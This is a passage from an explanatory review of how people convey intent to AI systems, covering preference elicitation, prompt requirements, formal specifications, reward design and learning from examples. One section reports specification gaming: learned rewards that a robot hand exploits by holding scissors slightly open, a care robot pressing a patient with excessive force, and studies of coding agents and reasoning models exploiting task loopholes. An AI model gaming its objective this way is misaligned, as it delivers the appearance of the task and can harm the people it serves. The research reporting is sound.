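Here *f(x)* is the unknown score of setting *x*, and *f\** is the best score so far. This rule can favor a setting because its estimated score is high or because the estimate is uncertain. The search therefore tries both refinements of what the user already likes and settings whose scores are still uncertain. It puts little effort into ranking settings the user dislikes, which suits someone who wants one good picture.

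Rajagopalan and colleagues apply this to users who can't describe what they want any more precisely. Their example is a woman trying to recreate the street where she grew up. Her prompts have produced something close, and she can't describe what is still wrong, but she can recognise a picture that is closer. Their system shows four pictures per round for 50 rounds. Some stay near the current best, and others move towards the picture with the highest expected improvement.

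The model represents each picture with about 16,000 numbers, far too many to search with 50 picks. Rajagopalan and colleagues therefore searched only a small family of changes that shift, stretch, rotate and bend this representation. With a person picking, the result scored 0.94 on a measure of similarity to the target, compared with 0.98 for a procedure that could use the target directly. When an automatic judge using the same measure replaced the person, the score was 0.92, so the person's picks contained useful information that the measure missed.

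Participants in this experiment had a fixed target image, so it shows how well picks recover what someone already wants, not how well they help someone work out what they want. Fifty rounds also means looking at 200 pictures, though better queries may reduce that number. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, report that adapting an image model to a user's style took fewer queries when they chose the most informative comparisons than when they chose comparisons at random.

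### Information is not the same as value

A system that only maximises information may ask about things that don't matter. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The system could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably better, even if the system is equally unsure of both answers.

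The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the final result from learning the answer. Pranav M R and colleagues write it as

V(a) = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | o)] − max_y E(U(y))

Here *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a result the system could produce, and *U(y)* is how well that result would suit the user. The first term is the expected quality if the system gets the answer before picking the best result it can. The second is the expected quality if it picks now. If every possible answer would lead to the same icon, the two terms are equal and asking the question doesn't improve the expected quality, even if the answer is very uncertain.

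Wen and colleagues use a simpler rule. They multiply the uncertainty about a feature, measured as its *entropy* in bits, by a weight for how much the feature affects the result:

score = α_v · H(v)

In the following invented example, a wrong direction for the boot costs the hiker one point of satisfaction, and wrong lettering costs nine.

| Feature | What the system believes | Entropy *H* | Weight *α* | Weighted entropy | Value of information |
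|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the boot | Four directions, equally likely | 2 bits | 1 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Lettering | 80% none, 20% some | 0.72 bits | 9 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The system should ask about the lettering, even though it is far less certain about the direction. The last column gives the expected number of points that asking would save. Without asking, the system would choose no lettering and be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. It would get the direction wrong 75% of the time, but each mistake would lose only 1 point, so the expected loss would be 0.75 points.

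Weighted entropy is a shortcut that doesn't always favor the same question as the full value formula. Suppose one feature has two equally likely options, and another has eight, one with a 60% chance and the other seven sharing the rest equally. The second feature has twice the entropy (2.1 bits against 1), but the system's best guess about it is wrong less often (40% of the time against 50%). If mistakes about either feature are equally bad, the shortcut favors asking about the second feature, while the full formula favors asking about the first.

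Both approaches also require knowing which features matter, which is itself part of the user's intent. Wen and colleagues estimate this with a language model. Precise weights may not be essential, at least for scoring. Pranav M R and colleagues scored their assistants once with importance weights and once with all details counted equally, and both scores ranked every evaluation identically. However, they had chosen which details to hide in proportion to their importance, so few of the hidden details were trivial.

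The formula also covers only the next question. Asking whether the app is for mountaineers or families may not change the icon much by itself, but the answer can show which question to ask next. The guarantee about asking one question at a time applies to information, not to value.

### What each answer costs

Each pick gives the system more information when there are more candidates, but the user has to look at them all. Showing all 1,024 icons at once would reveal the hiker's choice in one round. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this kind of question as unreasonable and recommend questions that have only a few answers but still divide the possibilities evenly.

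The best number of candidates depends on how long the system takes to produce them. Suppose that generating a batch takes ten seconds and the hiker looks at each icon for two:

| Candidates per round | Rounds needed | Icons she looks at | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 min 20 s |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 min 30 s |
| 32 | 2 | 64 | 2 min 28 s |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 34 min |

A batch of four is the best of these because each doubling of the batch adds only one bit but doubles the time spent looking at outputs. If generation were instant, batches of two and four would tie at 40 seconds. On the same figures, a sentence that correctly fixes six features saves three rounds with batches of four, so it is worth writing if it takes less than 54 seconds.

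Some evidence supports the assumption that people spend longer looking when there are more candidates. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 study in which 360 people used six kinds of feedback form to improve text summaries or photographs. People took longer per round when they rated several options instead of one, and when they ranked several instead of comparing two. They spent less time per item comparing two options than rating a single one.

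The user's time also determines when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues take the information each question should provide, subtract a penalty for the time it takes, and stop when even the best remaining question scores below zero. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of the user's time a bit of information is worth. The value of information makes that decision easier because it measures how much a question should improve the result, which people can weigh against their time. This is the same trade-off as in Li and colleagues' formula, applied to one question instead of a whole method.

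### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the user's preference doesn't change. If the hiker stops liking rugged icons in the third round, strict elimination has already removed the icon she now wants, and a system with adjustable weights needs several more answers to bring it back. Ou and colleagues note that preferential Bayesian optimisation also assumes a fixed preference and can only treat a change of mind as noise.

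The theory also assumes that the list contains the right answer. Perhaps the hiker would love an icon that looks embroidered, but none of the ten features concerns texture. Her picks will lead to the best icon on the list and may give no sign that a better one exists outside it. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by letting a language model propose new features during the session and adding an "Other" option to every question. Nowak offers a safeguard for learning rules from labelled cases. The system spends a third of its questions on the efficient search, a third on random cases, and the last third on cases where the two resulting rules disagree. It then keeps the rule that makes fewer mistakes on those cases. This limits the damage from a bad list, but the system still returns the best rule on the list.

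Finally, people must answer honestly and consistently. A hiker who found the earlier candidates too fussy might pick one that is far too plain, to push the system towards simpler icons, and the system would infer that she likes icons that plain. People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. The Bradley–Terry model implies that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time will pick A over C 90% of the time.

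Sometimes people have no preference to report. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out of their model. Ou and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an option in every form, but discarded those answers in the forms based on comparing or ranking because the search method could not use them. Yet the answer is informative. When the hiker says she doesn't know whether she wants lettering, the system learns that she has no preference, rather than one she left out, and it can show her both versions.

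## How much of the intent survives in a written specification?

A written specification can in principle convey more than many rounds of choosing among outputs. Specifications range from loose to strict. A prompt is the loosest kind and relies on the system to fill the gaps sensibly. Tests and formal properties are stricter because a computer can check them. A system optimises a reward function as written, including any mistakes.

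### Requirements that a prompt omits

The hiker's prompt only has to work once, but a company that builds a travel adviser on a language model needs a prompt that works for every customer, including those who need a visa. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to the requirements that such a prompt leaves out.

The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from published prompts, and a language model proposed others by listing possible failures and studying faulty outputs. Each requirement had to be considered important by at least one of three human annotators. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a second language model then checked the outputs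 against all 20.

The models met unstated requirements by default, meaning in at least 98% of their outputs, in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. The difference makes sense because a summary suits almost any answer, while a weather warning suits only some trips. Developers also seem to put the wrong things in their prompts. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements found in real developers' prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them.

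Relying on a model's defaults is risky because they change. When the model or the rest of the prompt changed, results were about twice as likely to get worse on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, for example, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who likes a prompt's results therefore can't easily tell how much they depend on the prompt and how much on one model's defaults.

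Stating every requirement does not reliably solve the problem. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, only about one output in 20 would meet all 19 requirements. The failures probably cluster, so the true share is likely higher, but a developer who needs all 19 would still often get outputs that miss at least one.

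Some requirements conflicted, as when making a product description easy to skim clashed with other rules about its format. But GPT-4o also became 81.3% less accurate at using analogies and examples, a requirement that didn't obviously conflict with any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models could attend to only a limited number of instructions at once.

They therefore tried leaving requirements out on purpose. One procedure searched for the subset of requirements that, when included in the prompt, gave the best results on all 20. Accuracy rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41–45% shorter. Another procedure, which mostly reordered and merged the requirements, raised accuracy by 5.8%. Both procedures need the full list and a way to check every item on it, so the developer must still write the long specification even if the prompt is short.

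These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably follow longer lists of instructions. Defaults may remain fragile for longer, because better instruction-following doesn't help with requirements left out of the specification.

### Tests, contracts and proofs

Software developers can state some requirements in a form that a computer can check. Lahiri calls the automatic translation of informal wishes into such statements *intent formalization*. His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which has two reasonable readings. From the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A user who wants the second result could specify it at four levels of strictness:

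| Form | What it states | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on this input |
| Code contract | A condition that links each result to its input | Checks the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | A condition that must hold for every possible list | Tries to prove that the program always meets it |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates a correct program from the description |

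The last form already works in some narrow areas. A system called 3DGen translates the documents that define network protocols into a specialised notation, from which other software generates provably correct code for reading the messages. It has handled 20 standard formats.

A strict specification can still be wrong. Lahiri gives a code contract for the second reading of "remove duplicates". It requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs once in the input be in the result. For the list above, [1, 1, 3, 4] meets both conditions, so a program could add a duplicate and still satisfy the contract.

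The central difficulty in Lahiri's account is that a computer can check a program against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. Software can still help find gaps. A specification should be *sound*, meaning it accepts correct results, and *complete*, meaning it rejects incorrect ones. Both can be tested with an example whose correct output is known, by checking that the specification accepts that output and rejects altered versions of it.

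This check exposed a mistake that experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty list always satisfies it, even when the two lists share elements. The specification also needed to require that the result include every common element. The check still depends on correct examples, and for a new program the user must confirm them.

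### Clarifying a request with tests

A system called TiCoder makes that confirmation easier by asking the user about one concrete case at a time. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, and a language model writes three candidate programs:

| Candidate program | Result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Lists each shared number once | [2, 3] | [2] |
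| Keeps every item of the first list that is also in the second | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Compares the lists position by position | [] | [2] |

TiCoder finds inputs on which the candidates disagree and turns them into tests. It first proposes a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. The user approves it, so TiCoder discards the third program. It then proposes a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user rejects it, so TiCoder discards the second program. The user has decided how the program should handle repeated numbers, which they may not have considered before. The approved test also stays with the program and can catch later changes that break the program.

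In a study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, and they reported less mental effort. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Generating enough candidates for a large program takes a lot of compute. TiCoder also detects ambiguity only where the candidates differ, so it may miss a misreading that they all share.

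### When words cost more than a formal language

Since so much goes wrong in translation, a user who wants something exact might do better to write it in a formal language from the start. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue in *Position* that formal languages become the better choice as tasks become more specific. They are responding to people such as Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in 2025 that the new programming language is "human".

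They measure a task's *specificity*, σ, by how much information the system needs about the result the user has in mind in order to produce something acceptable. If all results are equally likely, σ is the logarithm (base 2) of the number of possible results divided by the number of acceptable ones. When the hiker would accept 256 of the 1,024 possible icons, σ is two bits. When she would accept only one, it is ten. Wagner and colleagues then compare two costs:

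words: at least σ + Δ

formal language: H + R

Here *H* is the information needed to identify one exact result, and *R* is the redundancy in the formal notation. Δ is the extra length needed to describe a specialised subject in a language people use for everything. Words can't be the shorter option once σ reaches H + R − Δ.

Suppose *H* is ten bits for the icon, *R* is two and Δ is five, so the threshold is seven bits. If the hiker cares about six of the ten features, words take at least 11 bits and the formal notation takes 12. If she cares about eight, words take at least 13 bits. The formal notation still takes 12, because it specifies every detail, even those that don't matter to her.

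In the extreme case, a user wants one exact picture. There are 2^1,500,000 possible colour images of 250 by 250 pixels. With an alphabet of 32 characters, a description that can single out any of them needs 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. Most of those images are meaningless noise, so describing a useful picture takes far fewer characters, but a more exact request still needs a longer description. Wagner and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of the image generator Midjourney, in which people's prompts became longer as they revised them. This fits the theory, although people may also have written more because seeing the pictures made them want new things.

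The formula overstates the burden of using words for loose requests. Someone who would accept any icon needs to write nothing, yet the formula still includes the full Δ. It also measures length and leaves out the effort of learning a formal language. Wagner and colleagues say this effort raises the threshold but shouldn't remove it, though for some people it could. σ can't exceed *H*, so in the icon example, learning effort equivalent to more than three bits would put the threshold out of reach. A hiker who would need months to learn vector drawing therefore has good reason to keep describing the icon in words.

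They advise using words for the general idea and something more exact for the parts that need it. The hiker could ask for "a friendly boot print" and paste in the six-character colour code from her app's menus. The code specifies the exact green, so nobody has to name it.

### Reward functions and the people who write them

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns to collect as much total reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The function can be read only one way, so any gap between it and what was intended comes from the person who wrote it.

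People usually write reward functions by *trial-and-error reward design*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a designer writes a reward function, trains a system on it, watches what the system learns, adjusts the numbers and repeats this until satisfied. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind ten papers on self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that replied had worked this way.

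In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well the process works in a small simulated world, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this world consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

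Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could. 53% wrote a reward function whose best strategy differed significantly from the task. This can easily happen even when the reward function ranks the states sensibly. In an invented example, a designer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and nothing when it is both hungry and thirsty. Over 200 steps, an agent that walks between food and water might be fed for 100 steps, only hungry for 50, and both hungry and thirsty for 50, which earns 100 + 40 = 140 points. An agent that stays by the water and never eats can earn up to 160.

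The experts' remarks supported this explanation. The experts tended to treat the reward as a rating of how good each situation was, while the algorithm maximized only the total reward.

In addition, 68% of the experts overfitted the reward function to their own algorithm or settings, so it worked well with those but worse than an alternative with others. Booth and colleagues found the same problem when they tested 5,196 reward functions by computer. After they changed how heavily the algorithm weighted future rewards, or how fast it learned, the ranking of the reward functions was largely unrelated to the original. A reward function tuned by watching one algorithm can depend on that algorithm's quirks, much as a prompt can depend on one model's defaults.

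Knox and colleagues accept adjusting the goal by trial and error when watching the system changes the designer's understanding of good performance, as happens in criteria drift. They object to adjusting it merely to help a particular algorithm learn.

### Letting language models write the reward

Language models can now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that share a basic loop. A model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The method trains an agent on each one, scores the behaviour and returns the results to the model, which revises the best candidate. In one round, a model wrote eight reward functions from the same description of a task in which a robot had to press a button. The robot trained on the best function succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

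Such rewards often achieve higher scores than those that people write, but a high score doesn't always mean good behaviour. Of 67 simulated humanoid robots trained with these rewards, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark. Two of the study's researchers watched videos of the robots and judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot scratched a patient's itch successfully but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

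The study had only two raters, but a large study is hardly needed to establish that this is too much force. The case also shows a weakness of judging by eye. The raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things a video doesn't show, such as force. A person who picked the best of four videos could easily choose the robot that hurts the patient. A reward function can penalize force if the person writing it thinks to include the penalty.

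DeepMind (2020) uses the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that exploits a loophole in the stated task at the expense of the intended result. It attributes this to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewarded a robot hand for having a pair of scissors open. The hand learned to hold the scissors slightly open and collect points without completing the task. Rewarding open scissors was plausible, but the reward did not require them to open far enough.

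Looser specifications have loopholes too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for exploitation of these loopholes in already trained models working from a task description. Five of its eight settings involve no coding. *SpecBench* (2026) treats a coding agent's visible tests as a proxy for the real goal and scores the agent on hidden tests that represent that goal.

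### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these failures occur because the system treats the specification as the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that it instead treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, so her reward function contains nothing useful about lava. The robot then encounters lava on the shortest route.

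The method assumes that a designer is likely to write rewards that work well in the setting she has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward, test setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

The constant β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula in reverse: it considers many possible true rewards and calculates how well each would explain what Alice wrote. There was no lava in her tests, so a reward that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but can be fairly confident about grass.

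The robot must also act cautiously on this uncertainty. Suppose that each step costs one point, that the direct route takes five steps and crosses lava once, and that the detour takes nine. Three values for lava seem equally likely:

| Possible value of crossing lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| *Average* | *−5* | *−9* |
| *Worst case* | *−15* | *−9* |

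Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, because a robot that goes by the average will still cross the lava. In their simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. The advantage shrank when the robots first sorted terrain into known categories, because they could then mistake lava for the target.

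The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), instead has designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the system infers a common goal from these rewards.

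A more serious problem is that the method assumes Alice can predict roughly what a robot will do with her reward in the setting she tested. This was true of the simulated designers in the experiments, but many of the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied could not do it even in a grid of 16 squares. If designers consistently mistake a running total for a rating, the robot will draw confident conclusions from that misunderstanding.

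The same idea could apply to an ordinary brief. The hiker wrote "white on dark green" with only the standard icon in mind. When a phone offers a clear version without the green, a system that treats her brief as evidence of what she wants would infer that she wanted the boot to stand out. It would then look for another way to make the boot stand out, or ask her.

### What others can do with a specification

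When the hiker picks one icon out of four, nobody can tell from the pick alone whether she liked the boot or the lack of lettering. If she writes "no lettering", a colleague can read the rule, object to it and apply it to the next icon.

Knox and colleagues found a flaw in published reward functions for self-driving cars by reading the specifications, without training a car. They calculated the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total. The designers had presumably not noticed this while watching their cars learn.

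They then calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. Suppose that staying parked is worth 0 points, a successful trip 100 and a crash −50. Driving is as good as staying parked when the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 1/3, so the reward function would favour driving even if the car crashed on almost two trips in three. By this measure, none of the nine published functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of them came from a racing game and should be judged less strictly. Anyone who disagrees with the trade-off can point to the number that produces it and propose another. People can contest written principles for training AI models in the same way.

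A specification also covers cases its author never saw. A contract for "remove duplicates" applies to every possible list, while a test covers one. This helps only if the rule is right for the new cases, and Alice's wasn't. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by searching for environments in which a reward would lead to bad behaviour and showing them to the designer, who can then revise the reward before anyone relies on it.

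Choices between outputs can help with such revisions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each pair, and the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 12 agreements out of 15 give 0.6.

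Spacecraft landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on rewards from the group with the score, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups were tiny and their results varied widely, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. People with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, so it didn't save much work. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that the score can mislead designers if the stated preferences behind it don't reflect what the person really believes.

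## When do examples teach a system better than descriptions?

The practitioners who tuned a spacecraft's reward against an expert's marked clips used examples to correct a description. Examples can also replace the description, which is most useful for repeated tasks because the system can learn a rule from a few cases and apply it to the rest. If the hiker needs forty matching icons for her app's menus, she may find it easier to show the style than to describe it.

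### Many rules fit the same few examples

Sumit Gulwani's research led to Flash Fill, an Excel feature that completes a column from an example or two. Gulwani (2016), in *Spreadsheet Programming using Examples*, presents a typical exchange from a spreadsheet help forum. A user has codes such as 300_w5_aniSh_c1_b and wants to extract "w5". Two formulas do this, but they give different results on the next row:

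| Code | Take two characters, starting with the fifth | Take the text between the first two underscores |
|---|---|---|
| 300_w5_aniSh_c1_b | w5 | w5 |
| 300_w30_aniSh_c1_b | w3 | w30 |

The first row alone can't show which formula the user needs. *Programming-by-example* systems always have this problem. They typically build programs from a small set of text operations, such as finding an underscore or copying a run of digits. They search for programs that reproduce the user's examples, then have to choose among the matches. *ValiAssist* (2026) reviews several such tools, including Flash Fill, which ranks the matching programs, and Wrangler, which shows the user previews.

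A ranking is a guess about what people usually want, and it can be wrong. A user who gives an example in which ABCD_12 becomes 12 may want the number or everything after the underscore. If the text to extract appears twice in the same row, the example can't show which copy to take. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) shows that ambiguous examples like these can lead Excel and PROSE, another widely used system, to wrong results on new rows.

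Mayer, Soares and colleagues report in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* that people hesitate to use programming-by-example systems because they aren't confident that the resulting program is correct. The researchers tried letting users browse the programs that matched their examples, and also asking users about specific rows, much as TiCoder does with tests. Both approaches reduced errors.

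The choice of examples matters more than their number. Suppose the hiker's style can require, forbid or allow each of the ten icon features, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible styles. One icon that fits the style leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, because each of its features must be either required or optional. A second fitting icon that shares nine features with the first still leaves 512 styles. One that shares only six leaves 2⁶ = 64, since the four features on which the icons differ can't matter. She can then settle each of the other six features by judging an icon that differs from a fitting one only in that feature. Eight well-chosen icons therefore identify the style, while any number of icons that share the same nine features would leave 512 possibilities.

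An example can also show what to do without showing when to do it. *ValiAssist* helps instructors check the feedback that a language model writes for programming students. When an instructor rewrites one comment, the tool has to infer which other students' comments need the same change. The edit doesn't show which ones, so the tool shows the instructor where its inferred rule would apply.

### One filter, built in three ways

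Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared examples directly with two kinds of description. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral and attracted a flood of comments. Each person marked 100 real comments as ones to keep or remove. They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order, building a filter that would make the same decisions:

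| Method | What the person did | What turned this into a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Marked more comments to keep or remove, mostly ones the system was unsure about | Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier |
| Rules | Listed words and phrases to remove, with exceptions | Direct matching of the text |
| Prompts | Described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with sample comments if they wished | GPT-4 |

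People wanted to remove an average of 35 of the 100 comments, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 65% accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore focused on a different score, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of removed comments that the person wanted to remove. *Recall* is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The *F1 score* combines them so that it is high only when both are high:

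F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These were the average differences after 15 minutes, with statistically significant ones in bold:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with labels | +0.074 | **+0.205** | **+0.141** | −0.003 |
| Prompts compared with rules | −0.023 | **+0.232** | **+0.105** | +0.001 |
| Rules compared with labels | **+0.097** | −0.027 | +0.036 | −0.004 |

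Prompts scored higher on F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but they made about as many mistakes overall. The rise in recall means that prompts caught about eight more of the 35 unwanted comments than rules did. Since accuracy hardly changed, they must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. F1 does not include correctly kept comments, so the score rose despite these extra removals. Some participants would also consider this trade an improvement. One said that leaving in something unpleasant was far worse than losing a harmless post, because there is always plenty more to read. Another worried about being in an echo chamber and preferred to see even the comments that annoyed them.

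People writing prompts also reached 95% of their peak F1 quickly, within about five minutes on average, while filters built from labels or from rules were still improving when the session ended. The prompts' lead over rules shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.105 at 15 and might have narrowed further in a longer session. Their lead over labels barely changed.

The experiment doesn't show that descriptions generally work better than examples. The prompts went to GPT-4, which had already learned a great deal about insults and threats, while the labels trained a much simpler classifier. Wang and colleagues paired each method with its usual kind of software, so they didn't test what GPT-4 could have learned from the labels alone. People could also put sample comments in their prompts, so the winning method relied partly on examples.

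### Which preferences suited which method

Participants found labelling the least demanding and least frustrating method, even though it made them read more. They went through an average of 133 comments with labels, 127 with rules and 53 with prompts. The extra reading is a real drawback when the comments are abusive. Participants had no clear favourite when asked which method they would use in real life.

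Participants preferred different methods depending on what they wanted to remove. Labelling was easiest for people who had strong reactions to individual comments but couldn't say what the bad ones had in common. One trusted the algorithm more than themselves to find a pattern. People who knew the general category they wanted to remove, such as hate speech, preferred prompts because they could name a few words and leave GPT-4 to recognise the rest. Rules suited specific topics. For example, one participant said they would use a short list of words to avoid any mention of a bombing that had affected them personally.

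People who knew what they wanted found labelling indirect. One wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another worried that all the comments they removed might happen to contain the word "Texas", and that the system would then learn to remove comments about Texas. The spreadsheet example has the same ambiguity, but a person can read the two formulas and see how they differ, whereas people couldn't see what the label-trained filter had learned.

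### Why the filters stopped getting better

All three methods made it hard to refine a filter. With labels, people couldn't tell which of their decisions had caused a mistake, so they didn't know what to fix. With rules, they could see which phrase had triggered a removal, but a keyword matches both a threat to shoot someone and an ordinary use of "shoot".

People who wrote prompts struggled to convey matters of degree. GPT-4 often interpreted their descriptions more broadly than they intended, and treated calling someone a fool much like a serious attack. It also made mistakes that people couldn't explain. One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another failed to remove a comment that the participant had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to guess where a particular person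 draws the line between rude and harmful.

People also tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the ones they had, because narrowing took more thought. Adding categories raises recall but does little for precision, which levelled off or fell for both rules and prompts.

Revising a prompt can even make the results worse. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had 20 people use a language model to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Participants revised their prompts after seeing the model's ratings, without first rating any tweets themselves. After at least four rounds, only nine of the 20 had improved the model's accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against ratings that participants made at the end of the session, by which time the model's output could have influenced their standards. That influence should, if anything,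 have made the final prompts look better.

He and colleagues recommend labelling at least a small set of cases by hand before writing the prompt. These examples test the description, so they are useful even if the system never learns from them. Without such a test, someone who fixes one mistake may not notice that the change has caused others.

### Showing compared with telling

Experiments in which people teach other people avoid giving each method a different learner. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people in an online game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect valuable objects. The learner could see each object's colour and shape, which determined its value, but only the teacher could see the value itself. After each round, the teacher either typed messages or played the same level while the learner watched. Half the teachers could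 also see the colours and shapes, while the rest saw only the objects' locations and values.

The average final scores of the 164 pairs were:

| | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so written advice didn't help when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Those teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round because the objects had changed. Demonstrations worked equally well either way, because the learner could see that the valuable objects the teacher collected were pink circles, even if the teacher didn't know it.

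When teachers could see the colours and shapes, words and demonstrations led to similar scores, but people who watched demonstrations learned only the rough rule that circles were good. Only people whose teachers described what teacher and learner could both see gave enough weight to the more exact rule that circles of one colour were worth the most.

This precision matters more for complicated rules. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, ran a similar game with 416 people and three levels of difficulty. The easiest rule depended on one feature, such as colour. A harder one might make filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable. People learned less well as the rules became more complex, but the decline was much steeper with demonstrations than with words, and people taught by demonstration tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment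 with 568 people, hiding the objects' features from the teachers again hurt teaching in words but had little effect on demonstrations.

In the second experiment, people who demonstrated the harder rule also said the game was easy, but the people watching them said it was hard. Teachers have to work out a rule to describe it, but they can demonstrate it and leave that work to the learner. This may be why Wang's participants found labelling so undemanding, since they left the classifier to find the pattern.

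Difficulty has a similar effect on simulated agents. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks on a game in which an object's colour and shape determined its value. The teacher network could send either ten symbols, whose meanings the pair had to invent, or two demonstrations of the best choice among three objects. On new versions of the game, demonstrations worked better when there were three colours and three shapes, but the invented language worked better when there were four or more of each.

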